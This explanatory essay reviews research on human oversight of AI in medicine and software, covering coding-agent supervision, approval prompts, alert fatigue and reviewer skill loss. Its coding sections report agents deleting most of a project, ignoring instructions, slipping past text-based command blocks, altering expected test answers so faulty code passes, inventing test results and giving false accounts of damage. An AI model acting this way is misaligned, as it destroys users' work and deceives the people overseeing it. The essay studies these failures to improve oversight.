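| First scan | Second scan: both find no clot | Both find a clot | Only the radiologist finds a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 54% | 15% | 31% |
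| Only the AI found a clot | 65% | 31% | Not reported |

Treatment may have dissolved some of the clots in the first row before the second scan, so these cases are not necessarily radiologists' mistakes. In the second row, some of the 31% may be clots that the radiologist wrongly dismissed, and others may have formed later. Judging from the percentages, the samples are also very small, with about 48 patients in the first row and 26 in the second, all of whom had some reason to return.

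### Removing one of two readers

The large reductions in reading work come from breast screening, where two radiologists have traditionally read each scan. Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) cite two trials in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading performed as well as standard double reading with 44% less reading work. In a British trial, AI replaced the second reader, and human reading fell by 46% with equivalent performance. The article is an opinion piece, and Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging equipment, but the trials are separate work.

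The saving in the British trial is close to the half expected from dropping one of two readers, so it is little evidence of whether AI helps a person read a scan faster. It shows that an organisation can save a lot of effort by deciding that one human check is no longer needed. Both trials also tested whether the results got worse, which the note-writing studies did not. In both, a radiologist remained responsible for the result.

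The same approach might work for tissue samples. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes skipping the second pathologist's review when the AI is confident that a sample is cancerous. This would have applied to 172 of 250 biopsies, and the AI was right about all 172. That is promising, but although the researchers set the required accuracy in advance, they chose the confidence cutoff using these same biopsies. Even if they had chosen the cutoff beforehand, 172 correct answers out of 172 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.7%.

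### How often wrong advice does harm

Guo and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases, once with the AI's answer and once without, at least four weeks apart. With AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% and the median time per case fell from 95 seconds to 76. Pathologists who were right without the AI adopted a wrong answer from it in only 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%).

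That rate is low mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. It gave a wrong answer in only 120 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the AI can't have turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. The pathologist had been right without AI in 34 of the 120 readings, and switched to the AI's wrong answer in 12 of those, about a third.

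The 0.2% measures how much harm this AI did on these cases. The one in three is a better guide to how well pathologists protect patients from the AI's mistakes, though 34 readings are too few for a precise estimate. If a weaker AI were wrong in 10% of readings and pathologists responded the same way, harm would rise to about 1% of readings. An AI's error rate can also differ greatly between tasks. On a harder task outside the trial, predicting whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes, the same AI raised a false alarm for 95 of 300 patients without such spread.

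With AI, 32 readings went from right to wrong, including the 12 in which the pathologist adopted its wrong answer. The AI's correct advice turned 473 wrong diagnoses into right ones, but in another 324 readings the pathologist stayed wrong even though the AI was right. A pathologist who copied the AI every time would have been right in 97.7% of readings, compared with the 91.7% that pathologists achieved with its help. As in the Wikipedia fact-checking experiment, people lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

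That makes the case for human review harder to judge than it would seem from the 0.2%. Review lowered accuracy on these cases. It is useful for catching errors on cases the AI handles badly, but pathologists were poor at that too, because the AI mostly failed on cases they also found difficult. Working alone, they were right in only 28% of the readings in which the AI was wrong.

### Utah's plan to reduce checking in stages

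Someone has to decide when doctors can check an AI less as it proves reliable, and Utah has set a schedule in advance. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a wrong choice can do.

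| Patients | Physician's role | What the check can still do |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Stop an error before it reaches the patient |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Correct an error after the patient has the prescription |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Reveal a pattern of errors |

If a physician reviews an AI's prescriptions later instead of approving them first, the review can no longer prevent an error. A hundred prescriptions with no mistakes would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. If the physician notices only 70% of errors, that limit rises to about 4.3%. Moving to later review therefore requires evidence of how well the physician catches errors, as well as how often the AI makes them. For some patients, the physician could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, which would show how often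 the two differ. The errors found should also be minor enough to correct with a message to the patient, and the later reviews should happen soon enough for that message to help.

By the 500th patient, a perfect record would bring the limit down to about 0.6%, if the reviews caught every error. But they may miss some, because the physician sees the same photographs or answers as the AI and may make the same mistake, such as taking another skin condition for acne. Before moving to samples, Utah should therefore find out whether the patients' skin improved, whether they had side effects and whether another doctor later changed the diagnosis. It should also look at the patients the AI turned away, since an AI can keep its prescriptions safe by refusing people who need treatment.

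A weekly sample works only if the physician picks cases at random and checks enough of them. Suppose the physician checks 20 cases a week and recognises every error. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, the chance of finding at least one error in a given week rises from 18% to 64%. Finding one error or none in a week is therefore weak evidence of whether there is a problem. The pilot needs a rule, set beforehand, for how many errors over how many weeks would bring back full review. A substantial update to the AI should also bring back full review, because the results from the first 500 patients came from the earlier version.

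## Supervising AI coding agents

A coding agent plans and carries out software work by itself, editing files and running commands. A doctor reviewing a draft note checks a finished product, but someone supervising a coding agent also needs to check its actions, because it can delete a file or leak a password on the way to a correct result. Software does have checks that take little effort and that medicine mostly lacks. Developers can run tests, small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. They can also often restore an earlier version of the code.

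Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives an idea of how much there is to supervise. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, each of which set off an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. An AI model that classified the decisions in each session attributed about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it is finished, to the user, but only 20% of the decisions about how to build it. Experts, who are best able to check the agent's work, also got more of it per instruction, with about 12 actions and 3,200 words compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

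For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers put in much of their effort before the agent started, setting limits for it and planning the work with it. They rarely watched it run, but reviewed the result afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. Participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now.

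### Setting limits beforehand

Developers can keep a file of standing instructions for the agent, list files it must never delete, or run it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the agent can reach. Some developers in the interviews spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control whatever they did. One used an agent that another team had set up and didn't know which model it ran on.

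Written instructions are easy to give, but the agent may not follow them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In 56 of them, the agent failed to follow an instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction, and sometimes the software had cut the instruction from the text the model was working from when it shortened a long session to make room.

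A separate program can enforce a limit even if the model forgets it. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built *Hedwig*, an agent in which ordinary software decides when the agent has to stop and ask the developer. They compared it with Claude Code, which was given the same cautious developer's preferences as written rules. Another AI model judged that four of the 11 file changes needed the developer's approval. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code asked about only two, and made two changes without asking even though its written rules told it to ask first. With a more permissive developer, however, Hedwig stopped unnecessarily four times, and Claude Code never did. The developers were simulated and there were few tasks, so the comparison illustrates the difference but doesn't measure it well.

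Enforced limits have gaps too. Many tools block dangerous commands by looking at their text, but an agent that can't use the usual delete command can still delete the file with a line of Python. A sandbox avoids this problem, but it can also stop the agent from running tests or building the project, and people who have to keep making exceptions may switch it off. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who disabled delete protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

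### Planning with the agent

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the existing code and proposes changes before making any. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues revised these plans because a plan is easier to change than finished code. They also broke large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. They found it hard to know how much detail to give. If the firm that pays tenants £10 for each day without heating asks an agent to add this credit to its rent software, the agent may write the number 10 into the code. Any developer at the firm would have known to make it a rate that the firm can change. Spelling out everything a colleague would know can take longer than writing the code.

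Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, describe where the effort goes over a whole task. They watched 19 experienced developers work with their own agents for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The resulting framework has seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, correcting the agent, fixing things by hand, and updating the instructions and checks that later tasks will use. Park and colleagues adapted it from Sheridan's older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. In Sheridan's account, a person first makes a plan and then translates it into commands, but a coding agent can act on the plan as written, so a vague plan becomes a vague instruction. Their framework also makes reviewing a separate stage, because developers often stop watching once the agent is running and have to catch up afterwards.

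The researchers then used the framework to study 102 discussions on Reddit. Developers there put more effort into the plan to save effort later. They listed what the agent must not touch and defined in advance what would count as finished. Some asked the agent to question them until the plan left it no gaps to fill, or had a second agent criticise the plan. A few reported that agents with a good plan could run for days.

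These reports come from enthusiasts, in discussions that Park and colleagues chose because they contained so much about supervision. Even there, planning was not the main subject. Of the 1,114 passages that the researchers marked in a first batch of 30 discussions, 366 were about reviewing, 204 about planning and 73 about monitoring. These counts show what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. The researchers did not test whether more planning reduces later corrections.

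Developers may not read the plan properly either. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited their time on them or went straight past them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line. Postponing the check in this way is reasonable if changes are easy to undo. Another, having already seen the plan, barely reviewed the finished code, which works only if the agent follows the plan.

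Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make plans easier to check. It separates the agent's assumptions and main decisions from the technical detail, shows the evidence for each assumption, and lets developers comment on a particular line instead of describing it in a chat. In a trial, 16 developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

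| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Developers' questions, requests and comments | 54 | 83 |
| – about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| – about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Developers' accepted requirements that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time for the agent to carry out the plan | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
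| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

With Waypoint, developers raised more points and more important ones, but took more than twice as long. They scored no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan, and did not report a different workload. Even so, they were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan unsupervised (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38). A clearer plan may have given them good reason for confidence, but the quiz provides no evidence that they understood the plan better.

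Waypoint's separate instructions for carrying out the plan, rather than the review, could account for much of the agents' better record of following requirements. Those instructions tell the agent to run each agreed check and record the result, and six of the seven requirements missed after ordinary planning concerned promised tests, final checks or working in small steps.

All 32 results passed every test of the requested features, as did 16 more that agents produced without any plan. Planning made no difference to the test results on tasks this size. The tests covered the database and the server but not what users see on the screen. Fourteen of the 16 developers said Waypoint gave them more confidence for larger or riskier changes, but the researchers did not try changes of that kind.

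### Watching the agent work

Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. At most they glanced at it, or noticed that the agent was taking unusually long. With small tasks they could wait for the result. Reading the reasoning was also an unreliable check, since agents could give confident but wrong explanations for their actions. When developers spotted a problem, correcting the agent partway through often failed, so they stopped it and started again with a better instruction.

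Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that half of all Claude Code turns (the periods in which the agent works before it stops) lasted less than about 45 seconds. Watching these turns closely has little benefit. But by January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, which is longer than people can usefully watch a display where little happens. Developers in the study by Park and colleagues spent such periods planning the next task, supervising other agents or, in one case, watching YouTube.

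An agent can also require the user's approval before it acts. By default, Claude Code shows an approval prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts and over time stop paying close attention to them. At that rate, a user answers about 14 prompts for each one they refuse. The rate alone doesn't show inattention, because most of the actions may deserve approval.

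Anthropic describes a trade-off between protection and upkeep. A sandbox is safe, but someone has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do, and it breaks when the agent needs the network. Skipping all permission prompts takes no upkeep but gives no protection. Answering the prompts by hand falls between the two, and how well it protects depends on whether the user reads them.

Many users skip the prompts as they gain experience. In the autonomy study, people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

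### Less oversight, or a different kind

Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users decide on each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and approving every action adds little. The checking condition partly supports this view, since checking before every action takes more effort than it saves if errors are rare and easy to undo.

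Other sources describe less oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of the agent's turns. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that agents strain the usual means of human oversight, because a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it some freedom to decide how to pursue that goal. Usage data from outside Claude Code are consistent with this. Among agents that Anthropic's business customers and other developers built on its models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

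The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active supervision than it seems. A user who answers prompts can stop the agent by refusing one. Without prompts, the user can only interrupt, so some of the rise may come from users interrupting where they would previously have refused. At about ten actions a turn, users who interrupt 9% of turns step in about once every 110 actions. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting a mistake. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help or wanted to take over.

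A user who doesn't interrupt a turn may still check it by reading the changes afterwards and correcting them in the next instruction. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions are probably the ones for whom the agent worked well from the start.

The form of oversight has clearly changed. The new form may be just as good for work that a developer can inspect and undo, but it is worse for actions that do harm immediately. Nobody can interrupt a deletion that takes a fraction of a second, and reading a log afterwards does not restore the files or make a leaked password secret again. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its wider sample were irreversible. Asking for approval only before such actions would therefore rarely interrupt anyone, but it is difficult to recognise them in advance.

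### Approving commands without seeing their effects

Zhong and colleagues collected their 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe actual harm, and the rest describe security weaknesses, some with a demonstrated attack. Where the reports show whether users could recover what they lost, 40% of cases were at least partly unrecoverable and 29% took substantial effort to repair. Among the causes, the researchers counted failures of the user's review in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the user had a prompt but it did not give enough information to judge the action. (A few reports involved both.)

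Users who turned off the prompts often did so to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. At ten seconds each, 200 prompts take 33 minutes. Ten seconds is enough to read a short command but not to work out what it will do.

More time might not help, because an approval prompt typically shows the command the agent wants to run, not what the command will change. In one of the prompts in the reports, the agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", a routine way to install software. Approving it let the agent run whatever code was in setup.py, which the prompt did not show. In another example from the paper, an agent uses an ordinary-looking command to build a project that includes a malicious component, which reads the user's private login key and changes the user's command-line settings. To discover this before approving the command, the user would have to inspect every component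 the project relies on.

With a prompt like this, a check has almost no chance of finding the error, so a user's care or a larger penalty for mistakes would help little. The user is like someone who can see which exit an AI chose from a maze but not the route it took.

Reports like these can't show how often agents damage files, or whether skipping prompts makes damage more likely, because people publish dramatic losses and not uneventful sessions. Skipped prompts contributed to the damage in 28% of the reports, and Claude Code users run 20% to 40% of sessions with prompts skipped. The two figures cover different tools and periods, but their similarity is a reason not to blame skipped prompts for the damage without better evidence. Models caused or contributed to the damage in 168 of the reports by acting wrongly, and weak safeguards in the surrounding software contributed in 218.

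Zhong and colleagues propose showing people the effects of an agent's actions. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent work on what looks like the real files while it holds every change back. The user then sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, and names the file. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects, agents that could see what their own commands had changed corrected the harm in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes because YoloFS had held them back. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer responses from the user, and the agents succeeded as often as before. A list of changed files contains the information people need to spot a harmful change, but these results do not show how reliably they would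 notice one in a long list.

### Reviewing the result

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues talked about reviewing finished work more than any other part of oversight. The developers found an agent's code harder to review than their own. One who wanted to change a font size spent a long time finding out how the code worked. Corrections add to the effort, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others. If reading a change takes 20 minutes and the agent needs two rounds of corrections, a developer who rereads everything each time spends an hour reading.

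To save time, developers used four rules of thumb. One was to check the agent's plan instead of its code, on the assumption that the plan accurately described the work. In the Waypoint trial, a developer using the ordinary plan mode agreed on a plan to send requests for data through one new piece of code instead of changing 83 places separately. The agent wrote the new code but used it in only one place and changed the others separately, across 34 files. Someone who had read only the plan would have thought the software's structure was much simpler than it was.

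Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Testing is a much better check than reading the plan because it runs the actual code, but it covers only what someone thought to test. For example, a test that nine days without heating produce a £90 credit will pass even if the software pays twice whenever two engineers log the same day. In the Waypoint trial, one agent passed every test after finishing only the server work, leaving out the planned changes to the website and the mobile app. Agents can also interfere with the tests. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of agents that changed the expected answers so that faulty code would pass, and of one agent that invented its test results. One developer in the interviews would accept code unread if it passed, but only if people took full responsibility for the tests. That moves the effort from reading code to deciding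 what the code must do, which can be just as hard.

A third habit was to skim the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes, on the assumption that a serious problem would stand out. Before submitting code, one developer looked at the name and inputs of each function and asked about any that seemed unnecessary. This can reveal unnecessary functions, but not wrong calculations inside the functions that are needed. Summaries are a poor guide to errors the agent has missed. In the file-damage reports that describe the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11% gave a false account. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 engineers, whose most common concern, shared by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that get through review.

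Finally, developers trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Reading every line takes as much time as a real review, but a person who can't recognise a mistake will not find one by reading more. Another developer gave the same instruction to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the agents are right, but both can make the same mistake, especially if they lack a fact that appears nowhere in the code. In the interviews by Felder and colleagues, a plan failed because of a network restriction recorded only in another team's internal documents.

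Developers use these rules of thumb because they can't read everything that agents produce and need a check that is good enough. Dhanorkar and colleagues do not regard this as laziness. Whether a check is good enough depends on what happens if the code is wrong. One developer let agents "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. Another, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Both decisions fit the checking condition. The rules of thumb become dangerous when a developer carries them over from the prototype to the larger system, or uses several at once and counts them as separate checks. They may not be separate, because a plan, a summary and a set of tests from the same agent can all contain the same misunderstanding.

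Developers in the Reddit discussions also gave part of the review to other agents. Some used models from different companies, hoping they would have different weaknesses. Others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a single general review produced generic advice. The developer then reviewed the code after other agents had removed the obvious mistakes. When a problem kept recurring, some developers wrote a program to check for it automatically, for example by running the most relevant test after each edit. These checks save the developer from repeating the same correction, but someone has to build and maintain them. Park and colleagues recorded what developers did and why, but did not record whether the software had fewer errors as a result.

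Some developers did parts of the work themselves so that they would still understand the code. In the survey by Shukla and colleagues, 12 of the 21 engineers worried about losing that understanding. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones rather than at every step, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### Whether agents save time overall

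The research organisation METR (2026) has tried twice to measure whether AI saves developers time over a whole task. It asked experienced developers to list tasks from their own projects, then decided at random which ones they could use AI for.

In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but developers believed that AI was making them faster. The result is now out of date, because agents have improved greatly and far more developers use them.

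A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI. Among the 47 new developers, they took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no saving at all, with intervals from 38% less to 9% more and from 15% less to 9% more. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the estimates from the two trials work out as follows:

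| Developers | Period | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | Early 2025 | 71 minutes |
| Second trial, returning developers | From August 2025 | 49 minutes |
| Second trial, new developers | From August 2025 | 58 minutes |

METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to risk doing by hand, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so the true time saving is likely to be larger than the trial measured. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part. Developers running several agents also worked on something else while they waited, and had trouble saying how long any one task had taken. METR thinks developers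 gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

Agents can also increase the amount of code that people have to check. Suppose a company's engineers produced 45 times as much code a day with agents as without them. The increase in useful work could be smaller, since an agent can use many lines where a person would use few, but all the code would need some kind of check. An engineer who had spent ten minutes a day reading new code would need seven and a half hours to read 45 times as much with the same care.

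## How volume and lack of practice weaken review

An engineer with 45 times as much code to read can skim all of it or read a small part properly. Reading a small part properly usually catches more problems, because a reviewer has to understand code before finding anything wrong with it.

Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes for a queue of 60 items, such as changes to a program. Grasping what an item does takes one minute. If the item has a flaw, t further minutes of looking will find it with probability 1 − exp(−t/5), which is 18% after one minute, 45% after three and 63% after five. A reviewer who divides the hour equally among k items has 60/k − 1 minutes to look for flaws in each, and on average finds

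(share of items with a flaw) × k × (1 − exp(−(60/k − 1)/5)).

The table gives the value of everything after the first factor, which is the yield of the hour. The last column repeats the calculation for items that take only 30 seconds to understand.

| Items reviewed | Chance of finding a flaw (1 minute to grasp) | Yield (1 minute to grasp) | Yield (30 seconds to grasp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 6.3 | 6.7 |
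| 15 | 45% | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 18% | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| 60 | 0% | 0 | 5.7 |

If one in ten of the 60 items in the queue has a flaw, six are flawed. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each of 15 items finds an average of 0.68 flawed items, one who picks 30 finds 0.54, and one who opens all 60 finds none. Even the best of these plans misses more than five of the six on average. Spending four minutes on every item would take four hours.

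When items take 30 seconds to grasp, the best number to review rises from about 15 to about 23, and the yield rises to 7.9. If grasping them took no time, the reviewer would do best to spend a minute on each of the 60 items, for a yield of 10.9. A clear list of what an agent changed, like the one in YoloFS, can reduce the time needed to grasp each item.

Ranking the items by risk can help more. Suppose a program puts four of the six flaws among the top 15 items. Reviewing those 15 finds 1.8 flaws, nearly three times as many as reviewing a random 15. Stopping there also matters more than before, because a reviewer who goes on to 20 items finds only 1.4. But nobody looks at the other 45 items, which contain two flaws, and if the ranking consistently underrates one kind of flaw, that kind will be missed every time. Letting an AI decide the cases it is confident about carries the same risk. Reviewing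 a few low-ranked items at random would eventually reveal the problem.

These sums assume that the reviewer searches equally well throughout the hour, however rarely a flaw turns up. People often don't.

### Alert fatigue

Hospitals have long given people too much to review. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs, and record systems remind them about vaccines and tests. Doctors can get so many alerts that they stop responding to them, which is usually called alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many overrides are correct, because the doctor has information about the patient that the software lacks.

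Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013, when alerts came from fixed rules rather than modern AI. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient within a year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders.

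Repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts. Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. This is understandable, since a repeated warning rarely contains new information.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people stop responding to an alert because they get used to it. They followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, which was for flu vaccination. More patients have already had the vaccine later in the season, which could explain that fall. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, and an earlier trial they cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

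In a survey for *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 76% of physicians found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the number of them, and 55% admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. Removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what the physicians prescribed, so those alerts had apparently influenced few decisions. The result doesn't show whether physicians read the remaining alerts more carefully.

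*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) studies a hospital that ranks its alerts by risk. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders 0.99%. Mandatory alerts presumably leave the doctor little choice, so their high rate is little evidence of attention. Reminders made up 42% of all alerts but accounted for only 1.3% of the prescriptions stopped. Dropping them would save doctors a lot of reading, but it would let through 517 prescriptions that the reminders had stopped.

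### Attention over a long session

In the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty, and many laboratory experiments have since found similar declines. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a decline in real work, using records from the English screening programme. In these records, 360 specialists read breast scans from 1,069,566 women and chose when to take breaks.

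The specialists' rate of finding cancer did not fall even after they had read 200 women's scans, about two hours' work at the typical speed, without a 20-minute break. Over those 200, they sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per woman, and the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. They seem to have become less willing to recall a woman, without becoming worse at telling which women had cancer. In a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, a similar shift reduced false recalls by 19% over the first 100 cases, but it also reduced the number of cancers found by 5%.

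Radar operators could not pause the screen and might miss whatever appeared during a lapse in attention, whereas specialists reading scans could slow down or stop. A time limit based on radar work may therefore be wrong for reviewers who set their own pace, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting screening specialists choose the length of their sessions. An approval prompt interrupts the user at a moment they didn't choose, as a radar signal does, but it waits for an answer, as a scan does.

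### Fatigue and learned expectation

A tired reviewer may approve everything, and so may one who has learned that problems are rare. Rest should mainly help the tired one.

Experiments on rare targets show how strong the learned expectation can be. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners do this too.

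The habit is hard to change. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven attempts, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one attempt, which gave people bursts of frequent targets with feedback on their answers, helped them find more of the rare targets. It also caused more false alarms.

In the New York results, repeated alerts reduced acceptance but seeing more patients did not, which fits learned expectation better than tiredness. A hospital doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) made the same distinction, saying that doctors there did not rely on the record system's alerts because the alerts were ineffective, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

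The two causes can be hard to tell apart. In the English screening programme, specialists recalled more women again after a break, and the most after a night away from work. This looks like recovery from fatigue, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain it with a theory developed for rare targets, in which people gradually search less and require more evidence before they report one.

Breaks, shorter sessions and sharing the work reduce fatigue, but they do little for a reviewer who has correctly learned that 99 alerts in 100 are useless, because the next alert is just as likely to be useless after a break. That reviewer needs fewer useless alerts, or feedback on real and deliberately planted errors. Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its approval prompts. They may be tired, may have learned that most prompts are harmless, or both. Fewer prompts, reserved for riskier actions, would help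 in either case.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Taking routine work away from reviewers reduces the volume, but it also removes the practice through which they learned to recognise errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses an automatic checker and decides how much practice and training to pay for. Reviewers combine three kinds of evidence: what anyone could notice without special training, what their skill adds and what the checker adds. If they wrongly object to 5% of correct items, then

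share of errors found = Φ(√(0.25 + skill + checker) − 1.645).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. The square root is d′, a measure of how well reviewers tell wrong items from right ones. Each additional unit of evidence adds less to the share of errors found than the one before, so extra skill helps less when the reviewer is already good.

Suppose training raises reviewers' skill from 2 to 3. With a weak checker, worth 2.25 in the formula, they would find 75.8% of errors instead of 68.3%. With a strong checker, worth 16, they would find 99.7% instead of 99.6%, which hardly justifies the training. But if the checker stopped working, the same training would raise the share of errors they find from 44% to 56%.

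In Gan and Gan's simulation, each organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost, including the harm from missed errors. The checker then fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
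| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

In Gan and Gan's simulation, people with no training for the task find about 13% of errors, and reviewers who had relied on the strong checker do little better at first. They recover most of the difference because the organisation starts retraining them at once. These figures depend on the values Gan and Gan chose for the simulation and are not measured failure rates.

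The organisation with the strong checker foresees its loss of skill and bears all the harm, but still does better overall. Over a long history that includes failures, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker. It does worse during failures, when it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the medium checker, one that bears 30% of the harm finds only 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

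Lower average cost may therefore be the wrong goal if a failure could be disastrous. An organisation could instead require a minimum level of detection at all times. In the simulation, requiring reviewers to find at least half of the errors during any failure adds about 15% to the cost of the organisation with the strong checker and nothing to that of the other two.

Retraining people after a failure does not meet such a requirement, because training takes time. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training first helps in the fourth period after the failure, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required skill to still have enough in the third. An organisation can also keep a second checker, stop the work until the first is repaired, or have reviewers object more readily. When the strong checker fails, the reviewers who relied on it find 21.5% of errors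 if they accept false alarms on 5% of correct items, and 50.6% if they accept them on 20%.

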